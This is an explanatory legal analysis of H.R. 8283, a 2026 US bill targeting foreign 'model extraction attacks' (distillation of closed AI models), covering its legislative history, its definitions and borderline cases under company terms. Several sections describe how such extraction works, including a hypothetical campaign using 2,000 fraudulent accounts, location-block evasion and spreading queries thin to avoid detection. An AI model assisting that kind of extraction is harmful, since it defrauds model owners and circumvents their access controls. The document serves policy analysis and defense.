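# Defining and detecting improper querying of US AI models under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026

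## The bill and the practice it targets

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It concerns a way of copying artificial intelligence (AI) in which a foreign company sends an American AI model a large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. The bill would have the U.S. government identify those who do this without permission, publish their names, and consider trade restrictions and financial sanctions against them. As far as the public record shows, the bill had not become law by early December 2026.

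### How outsiders query a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to predict text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers set the weights during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights on servers they control. The bill calls a model that outsiders can use only through such servers a closed-source AI model.

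Outsiders reach such a model through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. An API request contains the model's name, a prompt (the text the model should respond to), and a key that identifies the customer's account. The owner's servers run the model on the prompt and send back the text it generates. The owner charges the account by the amount of text and usually keeps some record of the traffic. A short script can send requests around the clock, as fast as the owner's limits allow. Customers also accept the owner's terms of service, a contract covering who may use the model and for what.

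### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A small example shows the steps.

Suppose an engineer wants to train a student model to solve arithmetic word problems. She writes a prompt about a train that leaves at 9:40, arrives at 13:05 and stops for 25 minutes on the way, and asks how long the train was moving, with the working shown. The teacher model replies that 9:40 to 13:05 is 3 hours 25 minutes, and that subtracting the 25-minute stop leaves 3 hours. She saves the prompt and reply as one training example. Then she has a program write thousands of variations of the prompt, collects the teacher model's replies, and discards those with a wrong final answer.

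The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training, on a smaller and more specialized set of data, of a model that can already handle language. The training program feeds the student the prompt and the first part of the saved reply. The student assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program adjusts the weights so that the token the teacher actually produced becomes more probable. For a prompt *x* and a reply made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the program tries to lower this quantity, called the loss:

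L = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token at position *t*, given everything before it. If that probability starts at 0.2, the token adds about 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised it to 0.6, the token adds about 0.51. Over millions of tokens, the student's replies come to resemble the teacher's on the saved problems and, if training goes well, on new problems of the same kind.

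The student can learn much more from the full working than from the answer alone. "3 hours" gives it very little to imitate, while the working contains a method that also applies to similar problems. This is one reason a would-be copier might ask for explanations that an ordinary customer wouldn't bother with.

Distillation can also be done in other ways. A developer distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token, which carries more information than the text alone. An outsider using an API usually gets only the text, or the text and a few of the probabilities. The engineer could also have the student write the answers, have the teacher score them, and train the student towards those that scored well. The student then never imitates the teacher's sentences, but the teacher's outputs still steer the training.

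### Why the student gets behavior and not weights

None of these steps transfers the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and architecture (the layout of its calculations), and it may be far smaller. It learns the teacher's behavior mostly in the areas the queries covered. For example, the engineer's student improves at arithmetic after training on the train problems, but probably not at chemistry.

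Public discussion of the bill tends to blur the difference between copying a model's capabilities by querying it and stealing its weights. Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, told the local radio station WIRX that "It's called model extraction, or distillation", but the station's report, *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, described the threat as the copying of components like weights and architectures. The bill's opening section also lists weights and architectures among the things that foreign actors acquire through extraction attacks. Somebody who wanted the weights themselves would more likely break into a server or recruit an employee. The mistake probably does little legal harm, because that section is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, and the bill's operative definition refers to querying and to a model's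 capabilities. It does matter for gathering evidence, because an investigator who compared the two models' weights would find no match and so has to work from the query records and from how the two models behave.

Building directly on another company's weights is a separate practice and can be done openly. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Moonshot had released the model for others to use, so building on it required no querying.

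### Why distillation is often legitimate

Distillation is also routine engineering. AI companies train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones, so that a phone app or a busy help desk doesn't have to run the large one for every request. Academic researchers distill models whose owners permit it. Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese laboratories of illicitly distilling its Claude models, accepts that the method can be a legitimate way to train AI systems. Michigan Public reported that Anthropic objects to competitors using it to get powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than they could develop them. The bill's sense-of-Congress section similarly describes training that respects the owner's terms as "a legitimate research method", and the advocacy group FDD Action repeated the point in its endorsement, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model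 Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

Some definitions of distillation include wrongdoing. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article, defines it as something an AI company does "using false accounts". That is too narrow, because false accounts are a way to reach a teacher model whose owner would otherwise refuse access, and the training afterwards is the same with or without them. The wrong must therefore lie in how the copier got access and what the owner had agreed to, rather than in the technique.

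Improper use can therefore look much like proper use while it is happening. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that separating unauthorized distillation from the mass of legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought American laboratories could improve their chances by sharing information, and that the government could help them do so.

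The usual argument for congressional action is about cost and computer chips. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and FDD Action argues that Chinese firms get around the restrictions by distilling American models "instead of building" their own. This overstates things a little, because a distilled model still has to be trained on chips, and it normally starts from a base model that somebody has already trained at much greater expense. Distillation cuts the cost of catching up in particular skills. How much it cuts is a question of fact, and the bill would have officials estimate the damage.

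### What the bill would do

The phrase "improper query-and-copy techniques" comes from the press. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), published within hours of the bill's introduction, used it to describe a draft its reporters had seen. Neither the phrase nor the word "distillation" appears in the text as introduced. The bill's term is "model extraction attack", which in brief means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model. Bloomberg described the targets as entities in China and Russia, but the introduced text's "entities of concern" include any foreign person or organization that carries out or attempts such an attack, wherever it is based.

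The bill has four main steps. Officials would first assess which foreign entities have carried out model extraction attacks and which ones supply the fraudulent accounts used to gain access. The assessment would also cover the attackers' methods, any help from foreign governments, the economic and security consequences, and the strengths and weaknesses of available detection methods. Next, officials would name those responsible on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". An interagency committee would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a license. Finally, the President could block offenders' property and transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most US financial sanctions.

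Huizenga introduced the bill in April 2026 and offered a second version in June as an amendment to another bill. The two versions differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Step | Introduced text | June text | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess who is responsible | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | Duty |
| Publish the list | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | Duty |
| Vote on the Entity List | End-User Review Committee (several agencies) | Same | Duty to decide, either way |
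| Block property under IEEPA | President, through the Secretary of State | President | Option |

Under the bill's softer measures, the Commerce Department would consult model owners and academic experts, set up a confidential channel for owners to report attacks voluntarily, and publish advice on detecting and preventing them. The bill wouldn't make distillation a crime or give American companies a right to sue. It also wouldn't reach a US firm that distilled a rival's model in breach of contract, because the term "entity of concern" covers only foreigners.

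### The bill in Congress

Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, a fellow Michigan Republican. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 22 April to send an amended version to the full House. The legislative tracker The Lobby, in *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), recorded the vote as 43 to 0, and the Associated Press also reported unanimous bipartisan support. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memo that accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to look for ways to punish them. China's embassy objected to what it called unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. Chan was unsure how far the bill would get, since Trump planned to visit Beijing in May and might not want to upset Xi Jinping beforehand.

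In June Huizenga tried another route, attaching the model theft bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets military policy and spending levels. Because Congress reliably passes an NDAA, members try to attach other legislation to it. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), date-stamped 16 June, would have added the whole model theft bill to the end of the act as a new Division E. The print was the text of H.R. 8800, the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, according to the House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) page.

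The House never voted on the amendment. The Rules Committee decides which amendments may come to the floor, and its page for the defense bill, *H.R. 8800* (2026), lists more than 600 proposals. Huizenga's is number 152, in a second version, and lacks the "Made in Order" label given to amendments the committee allowed. The committee's one-sentence summary of that version mentions identifying foreign entities and reporting to Congress but not a public list or sanctions, so Huizenga may have trimmed his proposal to improve its chances. The House rejected the first set of debate rules on 30 June, 224 to 198, and adopted a second on 21 July, 214 to 211. Both allowed only amendments the committee had picked. Two days later the House Republican Conference announced in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the defense bill had passed.

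The committee probably left this amendment out because it was keeping export controls out of the defense bill, not because it opposed the amendment's substance, though it gave no reason on its page. It also left out several other export-control amendments, including a chip-tracking proposal that Huizenga had offered with a Democrat, Bill Foster, and the text of the Remote Access Security Act. That act had already passed the House on its own by 369 to 22, so its text wasn't left out for lack of votes.

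The House-passed defense bill does not include Huizenga's amendment, though another member's amendment could in principle have added something similar. The Senate has its own defense bill, S. 4784, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* lists alongside the House one. It is unclear whether the Senate bill has a provision on distillation. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed act with the Senate committee's version, and there was no sign of an agreed final text by early December. A distillation provision could still be added, because the negotiators who settle the final act sometimes add measures that were in neither chamber's bill.

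H.R. 8283 appears to have gone no further than the committee vote in April. Hansen was still urging its passage on 15 November. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Huizenga or another member will have to reintroduce it for it to be considered again.

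## What counts as a model extraction attack under the bill

Section 3 of the bill defines a model extraction attack in one long sentence, then adds a clause on evidence of purpose and an exclusion for permitted training. An official applying it would have to find four things:

1. a closed-source AI model with an American owner;
2. unauthorized extraction of that model's capabilities;
3. the purpose of replicating, developing, training or improving another AI model;
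4. at least one kind of improper querying: getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs.

If the owner permitted the training, there was no attack.

The definition seems not to have changed since April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) shows a single amendment to the bill on 22 April, which Huizenga himself offered and the committee adopted by voice vote. According to an endnote in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the amendment replaced the State Department with the Commerce Department throughout, except in one place where it deleted the Secretary of State without a replacement. The June text fits that account, because it gives the sanctions power to the President without naming a secretary. Its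 definition of a model extraction attack matches the introduced text word for word, including a typing error ("coordinated matter" for "coordinated manner"). The only related change is that Commerce, not State, would designate further countries of concern. The committee doesn't appear to have published a report on the bill, so there is no official commentary on what the definition means.

To see how the test works, suppose an AI company in Shenzhen wants its model to write better software. An American company sells access to a suitable teacher model, but it refuses service in China and forbids customers to train other models on the outputs. The Shenzhen company buys 2,000 accounts from a reseller, who opened them with made-up names and American addresses. Over six weeks, it sends 3 million programming problems through these accounts, asks for the full working on each one, and fine-tunes its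 own model on the replies.

The real allegations look much like this. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs.

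### The model and its owner

The bill defines a closed-source AI model by three features. Its owner has not willingly shared the weights or other information needed to recreate it. The owner sets the terms on which others use it. Outsiders reach it through an API or another interface the owner controls, and they cannot obtain, alter or host it without the owner's specific authorization. The teacher model in the Shenzhen case has all three features.

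A model is not closed-source if its developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, even if the developer also sells API access to it. The word "willingly" means that a model would still be closed-source if a thief posted its weights online, because the owner never chose to share them.

The bill defines an "owner" as a "United States person" with enough legal rights to permit or restrict other people's use of the model. A model that belongs to a French or Chinese developer has no owner under this definition, so querying it can't be a model extraction attack. The rights may come from a license and may cover only one "deployment" of a model, so a cloud company that hosts another firm's model might also count as an owner. The bill has no rule for cases where the developer forbids something that the host allows.

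### Extracting capabilities

The bill doesn't define "capabilities". In ordinary English, a model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as writing working software. The Shenzhen company extracts capabilities in that sense by collecting millions of demonstrations of them.

The bill's opening section, however, counts weights, architectures and "other technical characteristics" as capabilities, and distillation takes none of these. The Shenzhen company's lawyers could therefore argue that it took nothing the bill protects, but that argument would probably fail. The opening section isn't binding, and the argument would leave the operative definition covering almost nothing, since querying a model very rarely yields its weights. The Congressional Budget Office repeated the confusion in its May 2026 cost estimate, which described the targets as foreign entities that "illicitly access technical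 characteristics" of American models. A one-line definition of "capabilities" in the bill would remove the ambiguity.

It is also unclear when extraction is complete. If a capability counts as extracted only once the student model has acquired it, investigators would have to obtain the student model and test it. If collecting the outputs is enough, the American company's own records might be sufficient evidence. The wording favors the second reading, because the extraction has to be done "to" train or improve another model, so training comes afterwards. On that reading, the Shenzhen company has carried out an attack by the end of the six weeks, even if it then runs out of money and never trains a model.

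A failed attempt has smaller consequences. If the American company blocked all 2,000 accounts before they received any replies, the Shenzhen company would still be an entity of concern, because an attempt is enough to make any foreign company one. But the public list is for those who "conducted or directed" attacks.

The definition then refers to "such querying", although querying doesn't appear earlier in it. This doesn't matter for the Shenzhen company, which plainly queried the model. It could matter for a hacker who copies the weights from a server. He extracts a great deal without querying anything, so the definition, read literally, doesn't cover him. If Congress means to cover only querying, it could fix this by starting the definition with "the unauthorized querying of a closed-source AI model to extract its capabilities". Other laws already deal with breaking into servers.

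### Purpose, and how officials may infer it

The querying must serve to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The other model doesn't have to compete with the original. "Improve" is the broadest of the four verbs and might cover a developer who only uses one model's answers to check another model's work.

Companies seldom announce that they are copying a rival, so the bill allows officials to infer the purpose of querying from "the totality of circumstances". It gives four examples, all of which appear in the Shenzhen case:

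- **Volume and pattern.** This covers the number, structure, coordination and timing of the queries. The company sends 3 million problems in six weeks, all with the same request for full working.
- **Concentration on particular capabilities.** Nearly every query is about programming.
- **Coordinated accounts.** The 2,000 accounts work through different parts of one set of problems.
- **Timing against another model's development.** The queries arrive while the company is preparing a new version of its own model.

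Officials could also consider other circumstances, and they wouldn't need to find all four. The bill doesn't assign weights to them. Each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a software firm testing a product also sends large numbers of similar queries. The Shenzhen evidence is persuasive mainly because all four occur together. Timing is probably the weakest evidence on its own, because an AI company almost always has some model in development, so nearly any heavy use of a rival's model will overlap with that work.

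The inference clause applies only to purpose. A large number of queries may help show why someone was using a model, but it can't show that the names on the accounts were false or that the terms banned training. Officials would need separate evidence for those points, such as registration records and a copy of the terms in force at the time.

### Three kinds of improper querying

The Shenzhen company's querying is improper in all three of the ways the bill covers, though one would be enough.

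A company in China gets around an access control if it uses American addresses to obtain a service that an American company refuses to provide there. The bill covers "technical, contractual, or other access controls", identity checks and geographic restrictions. Returning through a new account after the model's owner has closed the old one would be another clear example.

It also uses false credentials, since the names on the accounts are made up. The bill covers "fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials", so a real customer's stolen API key would also count.

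Finally, it breaks a term that specifically prohibits using the model's outputs to train another model. Toner told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that the distillation they detected breached their terms, because the Chinese firms meant to train directly competing models.

The bill goes furthest beyond existing law where it covers breaking a training ban. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks an ordinary breach of terms generally does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer intrusion, however many queries it involves. He argues that false accounts and efforts to get around a cutoff could violate the act, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

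Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, criticizes the bill's reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and forbid plenty of conduct that poses little security risk. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. Under the bill, an American company could make an honest customer's future training runs count as attacks by adding a clause to its terms. But owners state what they authorize mainly in their terms, so it is hard to see how officials could identify "unauthorized" extraction without them. The bill also gives customers some protection by requiring a specific ban, since a vague rule against misuse wouldn't be enough.

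The word "contractual" may remove that protection. Terms of service are contracts, and if every restriction in them is a contractual access control, breaking any of them while collecting training data could make the querying an attack. Suppose a Toronto company signs up under its own name, on terms that allow training, but uses a personal subscription for business, which the terms forbid. On this broad reading, the company has got around a contractual access control, and officials would not need to show that the terms ban training.

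A narrower reading would keep the two grounds separate. Sokhansanj explains that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the computer fraud law as concerned with whether a person may enter a part of a system, not why they enter it. If officials drew the same line here, a contractual access control would be a term about who may use the service, such as a bar on customers in China. Terms about what customers may do with the outputs would count only if they specifically banned training. The verb "circumvents" supports this reading, since it usually describes getting around a barrier rather than breaking a promise. The reading also fits courts' practice of trying not to interpret one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless.

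The narrower reading is more convincing, but *Van Buren* concerned a different law, and the Court left open whether limits found only in a contract can count as limits on access. Some terms would also be hard to classify, such as a rule that nobody may access the service to build a competing model. Congress could remove most of the doubt by deleting "contractual" or by limiting it to terms about who is eligible to use the service.

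### Training the owner permits

The exclusion protects model training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within "a permitted exception", or has the owner's express authorization. Protecting compliance with the terms adds little, because a developer who complies with all of them will rarely have done anything improper. Express authorization may matter more. Suppose the American company signs an agreement letting a foreign partner train on its outputs, and one of the partner's engineers logs in with a colleague's password. The credentials are arguably unauthorized, but the exclusion should still protect the training because the owner permitted it.

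The bill doesn't explain what a "permitted exception" is or who must permit it. Since the rest of the exclusion concerns the owner's rules and consent, the phrase probably means an exception the owner has made. The bill has no separate protection for academic research or security testing, though Maldonado wants Congress to add one.

Changing the facts of the Shenzhen case shows which of them matter.

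| Changed facts | Model extraction attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The terms don't mention training | Yes | The company still used false names and evaded the location rule |
| The company is in Toronto, where service is available, and uses its own name | Yes | It still broke the ban on training |
| The same Toronto company, with terms that don't mention training | Probably not | It broke no training ban, used no false credentials and evaded no control |
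| The owner gave written permission for the training | No | The exclusion applies |
| The company is American | Yes, but with no consequences under the bill | The assessment, list and sanctions are for foreign entities |

### No minimum number of queries

The definition contains no numerical threshold. Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's figures for the three Chinese firms: about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. He suggests that DeepSeek's use may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. The largest figure is more than 80 times the smallest, but under the bill the difference would matter only as evidence of purpose. If officials had other proof of purpose, such as an internal email, a few hundred queries could be enough.

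A good reason to avoid a fixed number is that copiers could stay below it. The Shenzhen company's 3 million queries come to 1,500 per account, or about 36 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send. A per-account threshold would therefore miss the whole operation, and a threshold for the total would work only after investigators had linked the accounts.

A foreign developer can't tell from the bill how much use is safe, and officials can't dismiss a case because it is small. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect only a small number of people and entities, but this is a forecast of how the government would use its powers, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

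### What an attacker has to know

An attacker must have the purpose of building or improving another model, but the definition doesn't require the attacker to know that its access was improper. If the reseller had shown the Shenzhen company a forged letter naming the reseller as an authorized distributor, and the company had believed it, the company would still fit the definition because it used false credentials to collect training data.

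The bill sets a higher standard for the reseller, which counts as a fraudulent account network provider only if it acts "knowingly and intentionally". It is odd to require more of the supplier than of the company the bill publicly names as an attacker. The sponsors may have wanted to spare officials from having to prove what a foreign company knew about an American contract, which would often be impossible. But a company that was deceived about its access is a poor target for sanctions meant to deter, and officials could consider the deception only when deciding on penalties.

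Even for the reseller, it isn't clear what "knowingly" covers. He knows he is selling accounts, but the bill doesn't settle whether he must also know that his buyers are entities of concern, or that the model owner's location rules bar them.

### Who can be an attacker or an account provider

An entity of concern is a foreign person or entity that meets any of three conditions: it is located in a country of concern, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there; it operates under the direction or control of such an entity; or it conducts or attempts a model extraction attack. The last condition has no geographic limit, so the Toronto company that breaks a training ban becomes an entity of concern, even though Canada is a close American ally.

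A "foreign person" is anyone who isn't a "United States person", a term the bill doesn't define. American export and sanctions rules generally treat a company organized under US law as a US person, regardless of who owns it. If the bill used that meaning, a Delaware subsidiary of the Shenzhen company wouldn't be foreign, and officials would have to show that its parent had directed the querying.

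Officials might try to close this gap by reading "foreign" in the phrase "foreign person or entity" as applying only to "person". The subsidiary would then be covered, but so would any American company that carried out an attack. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. Whether or not that broke OpenAI's terms, the sponsors are very unlikely to have meant to expose American companies to sanctions intended for foreign ones. A specific rule for subsidiaries would be safer.

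The definition of an account provider is also broad, because it doesn't mention extraction. It covers any foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts through which entities of concern reach models that the owner's location rules bar them from using. A Chinese student in Beijing is an entity of concern simply because she is a foreign person in China. A reseller who sells her an account for help with her homework therefore fits the definition, even if nobody trains a model. The bill exempts anyone who creates or transmits location information so that people in countries of concern can use the internet for free expression. That should protect someone who only runs a virtual private network (a service that hides a user's location), but not someone who also sells accounts.

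In the initial assessment, however, officials would have to identify only those account providers that are entities of concern. An independent reseller in Vietnam might supply all 2,000 of the Shenzhen company's accounts and still not be covered, since he is not in a country of concern, takes no orders from one, and has queried nothing himself. This looks like an oversight, because the later routine assessments and the Entity List vote both cover account providers that facilitate attacks, whether or not they are entities of concern. IAPS recommends using the phrase "entities of concern" in the Entity List provision too, for consistency. That change would probably exclude the Vietnamese reseller from that provision as well, unless Congress also added account providers to the definition of an entity of concern.

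## Telling legitimate use from copying in borderline cases

If a foreign developer signs up for an American model under its own name, from a country where the service is available, its querying will usually count as a model extraction attack only if it breaks a term that specifically bans training on outputs. Many borderline cases therefore depend on a contract that the model's owner wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' outputs, but their wording differs enough that the same project can be legitimate use of one company's model and an attack on another's.

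### What the owners' terms allow

In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, the contract for businesses and API users, OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. Customers may still use outputs to train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. The agreement doesn't define "compete". A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. Officials judging this year's queries would have to use that version.

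The bill's exclusion for authorized training uses the phrase "Permitted Exception" without defining it. OpenAI's contract uses the same phrase for its two exceptions. The drafters may have borrowed it from there, which would support reading it as an exception the owner has made.

Anthropic's rules are stricter and less consistent. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers to use its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". Those terms date from June 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* page had recorded no change to them by October 2026. The terms also bind customers to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forbids using outputs to train any AI model without Anthropic's prior authorization, whether or not the model competes. The current version of that policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic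 API Usage Policy* page. Yet according to an Anthropic help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model*, customers can train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own. A customer could reasonably argue that the help page is the authorization, but that argument would be uncomfortable to rely on in a sanctions inquiry.

Subscribers to Claude's consumer app have a different contract, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which forbids developing competing products, "including to develop or train any" AI or machine learning models. Read literally, this wording counts any such model as a competing product, even a spam filter trained by a hobbyist.

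Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (April 2025 copy) forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it, or trying to extract or replicate the models behind it. A 2026 summary on ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* page lists the same two restrictions.

All three companies also limit their services to supported countries or regions. Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would also stop serving organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organizations operate. It gave distillation as one of its reasons.

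To see how much the wording matters, suppose a shipping company in Rotterdam uses an American model to label 200,000 customer emails as complaints, invoice queries or delivery questions. It then trains a small model on the labels to sort new emails in its own office.

| What the company trains | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email sorter, for its own use | Expressly allowed | Banned without authorization, though the help page allows it | Allowed, since it doesn't compete |
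| The same sorter, sold to other shippers | Allowed unless it competes with OpenAI | Same as above | Allowed unless it competes with Google's service |
| A general-purpose chatbot, for sale | Banned | Banned | Banned |

If the company used Claude, never asked for permission, and couldn't persuade officials that the help page was enough, it broke a term that specifically bans training on outputs. Under the bill, it would have carried out a model extraction attack. The definition doesn't prevent officials from pursuing a Dutch shipping company for sorting its email, though it seems very unlikely that they would.

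### Seven borderline cases

The table gives the most likely result under the bill's text for seven harder cases. The American model is closed-source unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Model extraction attack? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese university evades a location block only to benchmark a model | No | Its purpose |
| A Singapore startup trains a competing model on outputs, under its own name and against the terms | Yes | The ban on training |
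| A US firm does the same | Yes, but the bill's penalties don't reach it | Its nationality |
| A lab trains on a public dataset of outputs that others collected | Probably not | The lab did no querying |
| A lab distills an open-weight US model | No | The model isn't closed-source |
| A lab's engineers use a US coding assistant to write training code | Probably not | Whether using a capability extracts it |
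| A lab uses a US model only to grade its own model's answers | Only if the grades feed into training | What the lab does with the grades |

**The university.** Benchmarking means running a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers, which doesn't build another model. The university has broken the owner's location rule but lacks the purpose the bill requires, though proving that would be difficult. If its researchers sent 12,000 programming problems through ten accounts over a weekend, officials could infer a training purpose. Publishing the results would help the university's case, as would having no model of its own. If it does have a model, and the researchers use the comparison to decide what to fix, they are arguably querying to "improve" it. RTÉ reported in 2025 that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through virtual private networks, so evading the block is weak evidence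 by itself.

**The Singapore startup** is in the same position as the Toronto one in the discussion of the definition, and the answer is the same if its model competes with the owner's. That can be hard to determine. Suppose the model drafts shipping contracts in Malay and English. OpenAI doesn't sell a product for that, but ChatGPT can do it. Whether the startup has carried out an attack or done nothing wrong depends on whether the two compete. An official would have to decide what "compete" means in a private contract under California law. There may never be much case law to help, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send most customer disputes to binding arbitration.

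The startup's ownership could matter too. If a Beijing company owns 60% of it, Anthropic's ownership rule bars it from using Claude at all. Because this rule limits who may use the service, it would probably count as a contractual access control even on a narrow reading of the bill. Collecting outputs to train a model would then be an attack even if Anthropic's terms didn't mention training.

Because the bill penalizes only foreigners, the model's owner would have to rely on its contract with the US firm. It could close the firm's account and ask a court for an injunction, but damages might be small. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with no exception for breaking the training ban. A firm that paid $400,000 for outputs and saved $20 million in development costs would owe at most $400,000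 if a court enforced the cap. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the cap for willful misconduct. Under either contract, the Singapore startup would risk much more than an American firm that did the same thing.

The definition covers extraction through improper "querying", and the lab that used the public dataset queried nothing. It may not have broken a contract either. If it has no account with the model's owner, it never agreed to the owner's terms. Even if it is an OpenAI customer, OpenAI's ban applies to "Output", which the agreement defines as responses to the customer's own inputs. A separate clause confirms that responses to other users don't count. Anthropic's usage policy refers to "outputs" in general, so a Claude customer would be at greater risk of breaching it.

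The person who collected the outputs may be at greater legal risk than the lab that trained on them. The bill doesn't require the attacker to be training its own model, so someone who gathered outputs against the terms and posted them as training data for anybody to use seems to qualify as one. A lab that paid that person to do it could be listed too, for directing the attack. But if the lab found the files online, the model's owner would have little recourse against it under the bill. This is an obvious loophole, because a company that wanted to copy a model could wait for somebody else to post the outputs, or quietly arrange for that to happen, and investigators would have to prove any arrangement.

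**The open-weight model.** The bill doesn't protect this model because its owner chose to share the weights. A license might forbid using the weights to train other models, but breaking it would be a matter for the owner and the courts. The lab still needs to be sure which model it is querying. If another American company trains the open weights further in private and sells access only through an API, the result is a new closed-source model, even though most of its abilities came from the open weights.

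A lab that uses a coding assistant from OpenAI or Anthropic to write its training code probably breaks that company's terms if the two compete. OpenAI forbids using outputs to "develop" a competing model, and Anthropic forbids using its services to build a competing product. The bill's list of purposes also includes "develop". But this use doesn't seem to involve extraction, because the assistant's code runs the training and the new model doesn't learn to program from it. If any help with development counted as extraction, asking ChatGPT to tidy up the lab's hiring budget might count too. The sponsors can't have intended that, though the bill leaves some doubt because it doesn't define "extracting" or "capabilities". If the lab saves the assistant's sessions and trains its own coding model on them, however, that is ordinary distillation.

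The last two cases are plausible. The NSA, CISA and the FBI mention both an open-weight model and a coding assistant in their joint advisory of 8 September 2026.

Suppose a lab has its own model answer 50,000 questions and asks an American model to score each answer from 1 to 10. If the lab only publishes the average score, it has measured its model without changing it. But if it trains its model towards the answers that scored well, it is distilling the American model's judgment. This is a form of training on outputs, and is probably an attack if the terms ban such training.

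There is a wide gray area between legitimate use and copying. Developers test models largely to find out what to improve, so even a published score may affect later training. A sensible official would probably ask whether the scores went into the training program itself. The official couldn't tell from the query records, because the requests look identical either way, and would need the lab's own files or a witness.

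### The objection to relying on private contracts

Several of these answers support Maldonado's complaint about the bill's reliance on private contracts. It is odd for Congress to attach public penalties to a rule that a private company writes and changes for its own reasons.

The companies have changed what they permit before. In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred users from developing any "machine learning models or related technology". Two years later, its terms for the Gemini API barred only competing models. OpenAI (2023) at first banned any use of outputs to develop competing models, but by November 2023 its *Business terms* (2023) included the exceptions for in-house classifiers and for fine-tuning. Both changes helped customers. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025, by contrast, shut out companies whose conduct had not changed.

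Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms can take effect 30 days after it posts them and aren't retroactive. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes it judges will materially affect customers. But many customers never reread the terms. If OpenAI dropped its exception for classifiers, a foreign company that retrained its email sorter every month could become a model extraction attacker on day 31 without changing what it does.

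The owners also have mixed motives for these clauses. Anthropic says on its help page that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety controls, and that it can't monitor how people use them. The public might share these concerns. Anthropic also says that customers who train competing models are using its investment to build direct competitors. That is an understandable business complaint, but governments don't normally punish people for competing. If officials could list or sanction a company for breaking the clause, they would be protecting Anthropic from competition as well as the public from unsafe models.

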